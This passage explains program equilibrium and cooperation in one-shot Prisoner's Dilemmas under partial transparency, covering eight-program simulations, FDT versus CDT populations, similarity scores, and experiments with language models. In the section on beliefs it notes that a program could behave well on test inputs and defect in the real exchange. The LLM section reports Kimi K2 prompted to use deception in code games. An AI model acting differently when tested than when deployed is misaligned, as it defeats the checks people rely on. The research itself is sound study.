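False alarms waste exchanges and leave a defector with less to lose. A test that flags cooperators as often as defectors does not deter defection. False alarms do more damage if people can see that their partner suspects them and keep their own caps in response, because one mistake then prevents the whole exchange. In that case, a false alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the required detection rate to 46 per cent.

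Deterring one defector is also easier than competing with many, because cooperators lose 1 to every defector they fail to recognise. Without false alarms, cooperators earn more than defectors only if defectors make up less than (3*d* − 1)/(2*d*) of the population. That limit is a quarter at *d* = 40 per cent and half at 50 per cent. If the more successful type spreads, populations with the same ability to detect defectors can therefore end up with full cooperation or none, depending on their initial share of defectors.

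### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. Both players choose from the same finite list of programs, and a belief assigns a probability to every program on the list. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. The players are fully transparent if the belief always gives probability 1 to the right program. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

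Mutual defection is an equilibrium under any map, because a program that always defects does so whatever belief it receives. Whether cooperation is also possible depends on whether players can change what their programs do without changing how those programs look to the opponent. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every move, the list contains a program that looks the same to her opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game's pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises between programs, produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

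Suppose Bill and Rose have submitted programs that exchange caps. The list contains another program that looks just like Rose's to Bill's program but keeps her cap. If she submits that one, Bill's program receives the same belief and still hands over his cap, so she gets 3 instead of 2. The exchange was therefore not an equilibrium. Even if only Rose can do this, she will defect in any pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Bill will too, since he can always avoid a loss by submitting DefectBot.

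Extra information is therefore useful only if it reveals something about behaviour. Bill's program might learn the length, language and author of Rose's program and still have no reason to cooperate. Testing Rose's program on sample inputs protects Bill only if the program cannot distinguish a test from the real exchange. Otherwise, she could submit one that behaves well on every sample and keeps the cap on any other input.

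The theorem's condition is demanding, however, because each group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for every move. With eight programs and two moves, a player can have undetectable deviations only if her opponent's program receives at most four different beliefs. When the condition fails, cooperation may or may not be possible. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether an outcome sustainable under one map stays sustainable under a more informative one, since extra information can change what the programs do.

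Partial transparency also weakens the guarantee against betrayal. The belief-based version of DupocBot starts with a probability for each program its opponent might be. For each one, it searches for a proof that the program would cooperate if it were certain which program it was facing. DupocBot cooperates if the programs for which it found a proof have a total probability of at least α, a fixed level called its caution.

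Suppose α is 0.7, and the belief assigns 80 per cent to a program that provably cooperates and 20 per cent to DefectBot. The belief-based DupocBot cooperates, and if its opponent is DefectBot, it loses 1, because its proof was correct but about a different program. Even when the belief favours the right program, the proof shows what the opponent would do with full knowledge, but the opponent also has only a belief. A more cautious DupocBot is betrayed less often but also defects against more programs that would have cooperated, which is the false alarm problem again.

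### Eight programs under full transparency

Duclaux and colleagues then study a particular list of eight programs, with the same payoffs as our exchange of caps. The list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate their opponents:

- **TitForTatBot** copies the move its opponent makes against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
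- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent's moves.

Under full transparency, they found 21 "extreme" equilibria, which are the corners of the set of all equilibria, including those in which players randomise. These fall into three groups:

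| Extreme equilibria | Example | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | DupocBot alone | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 61% | 1.5 |
| 4 | DefectBot alone | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. They may otherwise submit CooperateBot or TitForTatBot, but DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria.

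This follows from the payoffs. If CooperateBot's probability were above 2/3, DefectBot would average more than 2, and a player would gain by switching to it. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 0 from DupocBot, and 3 from TitForTatBot, which cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot. When CooperateBot's probability is 2/3, TitForTatBot's probability must be at most 2/9 to keep OBot's average from exceeding 2, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot. A lower probability for CooperateBot would raise the minimum for DupocBot.

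Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common, to find out which equilibria a population would reach. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations converged to full cooperation. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them, and DupocBot was the only survivor in eight.

These results depend partly on which programs are on the list. Removing CupodBot changed little, but adding two "troll" programs reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. One of the trolls defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot, so it gives DefectBot an advantage. Also adding two programs that reason about what their own moves imply brought the share back to 100 per cent. One of these cooperates if it can prove that its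 cooperation implies its opponent's, and that troll does not defect against it.

The results also depend on how DupocBot plays against DBot and EBot, which is undecided because of the unsolved problem about short consistency proofs described earlier. The figures above assume that DupocBot finds no proof short enough and defects. If it finds one, both pairs cooperate, there are five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still defecting when the simulation ends.

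### The same programs with blurred information

Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency by giving each program a belief centred on its opponent's actual program and spread over similar ones. They measured similarity either by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs make different moves, or by syntax, comparing the structure of their code. The transparency level is the average fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so at a level of 0.5 the signal provides 1.5 bits on average.

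At each level of caution from 0.5 to 1, full cooperation became an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remained one at every higher level:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similarity by behaviour | Transparency needed, similarity by syntax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

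Every simulated population at or above these thresholds reached full cooperation, and none below them did. Most populations below the thresholds ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, with similarity measured by behaviour, populations cycled among four programs and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time. At a caution of 1, the programs need full transparency because any blurring leaves some probability on DefectBot.

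More information may not always produce more cooperation. If the undecided games go the other way, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, separated by gaps where it is not. The transparency level measures information about which program the opponent is, whether or not that information helps predict the opponent's move. A signal could distinguish perfectly between several harmless programs and still fail to distinguish DupocBot from DefectBot. All eight programs in each simulation have the same level of caution, so the study does not show what would happen if trusting and suspicious programs competed.

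### FDT agents in a population

So far the competitors have been fixed programs. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) reports that FDT does well in classical games, and has it compete against other decision theories in an evolutionary environment. His pragmatic standard is that we should use whichever theory maximises expected utility most effectively, since that is the aim of all of them.

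How well FDT does by this standard depends on whether its followers can recognise each other. Suppose a share *s* of a population consists of FDT agents who all compute the same decision function, and the rest follow CDT. Agents meet in random pairs and play for caps. If the FDT agents can recognise each other, they cooperate among themselves and defect against CDT agents. They average 2*s* and the CDT agents get 0, so FDT spreads no matter how rare it is at first.

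If FDT agents can't recognise one another, each reasons that cooperating costs her 1 cap and brings her 3 with probability *s*, the share of FDT agents in the population, because a partner who shares her decision function will make the same choice. She therefore cooperates when *s* is above one third. At *s* = 60 per cent, FDT agents average 0.8 caps. CDT agents receive just as many caps but give none away, so they average 1.8. CDT agents therefore become more common until FDT agents fall to a third of the population and stop cooperating, after which everybody gets 0.

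The FDT agents have not miscalculated, because they would have got 0 instead of 0.8 if they had all defected. But the CDT agents earn more in this population, so selection favours them. An evolutionary contest can therefore favour either theory, depending on how much its designer lets the agents know about one another. FDT agents who recognise half of the CDT agents they meet, and never misjudge each other, will increase their share of the population if they already make up more than half of it.

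### Cooperating on a similarity score

Agents might recognise one another without seeing any code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies one-shot games in which each program receives only a number indicating how similar the two programs are. Each program then uses that number to choose a move, possibly with some randomness.

Suppose Bill's program always cooperates with an exact match. Rose submits one that defects with probability *q*, and the score measures this difference exactly. If Bill's program responds by defecting with probability *rq*, she saves *q* by keeping her cap more often and loses 3*rq* because he sometimes keeps his. She gains nothing if *r* is at least one third, so a mild response to small differences is enough to deter her. Unlike CliqueBot, this kind of program can ignore differences in wording.

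The usefulness of a similarity score depends on what it measures. If it compares text, Rose could copy Bill's program and change only the line that hands over the cap. The programs would look nearly identical, so her deviation would be almost undetectable. Similarity also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two DefectBots are perfectly similar.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* distinguishes this kind of cooperation from repeated play. Two players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and learn only whether their moves have matched in every round so far, can sustain cooperation by defecting once they learn of a mismatch. The prospect of losing cooperation in all later rounds deters them from defecting first. The one-shot game has no later rounds, so the score has to reveal a difference before anyone moves. This kind of cooperation also differs from cooperation in a population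 where some procedure pairs agents with similarly cooperative partners, because the pairing already takes similarity into account and the agents do not have to.

### Experiments with language models

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a related idea on language models. The researchers describe a Prisoner's Dilemma to a model and give it a score between 0 and 1 for how similar it is to the other player, who also sees the score. According to the subtitle, such signals "can induce cooperation". In one control condition, the prompt says that the score exists but is not available, which helps separate the effect of the number from the effect of merely mentioning similarity. The researchers also vary whether they describe the payoffs as points or as a ranking of outcomes.

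In the game with submitted programs, a program that defects more often can change the score and provoke a defection. Here, the model receives the score before it chooses, and its choice cannot change the score, so CDT recommends defecting whatever the score is. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a model thinks the other player will match its choice with probability *p*, cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff when *p* is above three quarters. An EDT agent would then cooperate, and so would an FDT agent who thought the match came from a shared decision function. But we cannot infer either kind of reasoning from cooperation alone, because a model might also cooperate out of care for similar models, as in Schwarz's example of Twinky and her clone, or because it has learned to associate similarity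 with cooperation.

Other experiments test whether language models can read strategic code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when random strings replaced the names in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

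If a reader were 88 per cent accurate about cooperators and defectors alike, it would easily pass the detection thresholds calculated above. But the programs came from a public library and were not written to fool a reader. The question was also easier than the one DupocBot has to answer, because a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still defect against the player reading it, as the troll programs do.

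Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In each of ten stages, each player wrote a program after seeing the code its opponent had used in the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. Some players were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. The selfish and deceptive players moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents.

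The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model moved towards simpler programs that reciprocate the opponent's earlier moves, such as versions of Tit-for-Tat. These programs can punish a defection in a later round, so their cooperation does not show that language models can sustain a one-shot program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models could be proved safe with machine-checked proofs.

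They also applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of the three kinds of player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive players could form stable populations. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and when one takes a coin of the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points. The purely selfish players always took over in this game. These populations are stable only against the other two sets of instructions, and only for programs written by one model, whereas a program equilibrium must withstand every program a player could submit.

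Lin and colleagues go further in adapting to an opponent's code. Their method holds one player's program fixed while a language model repeatedly rewrites the other's, using the payoffs and the results of software tests as feedback. The players then swap roles. The method worked in several coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task on a grid. Players in such games mostly want the same outcome, so success there is weak evidence of protection from betrayal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a perfect version of the method would learn to cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

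Even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, players may not learn to reach it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents trained by reinforcement learning could see each other's policies but did not converge to cooperation.
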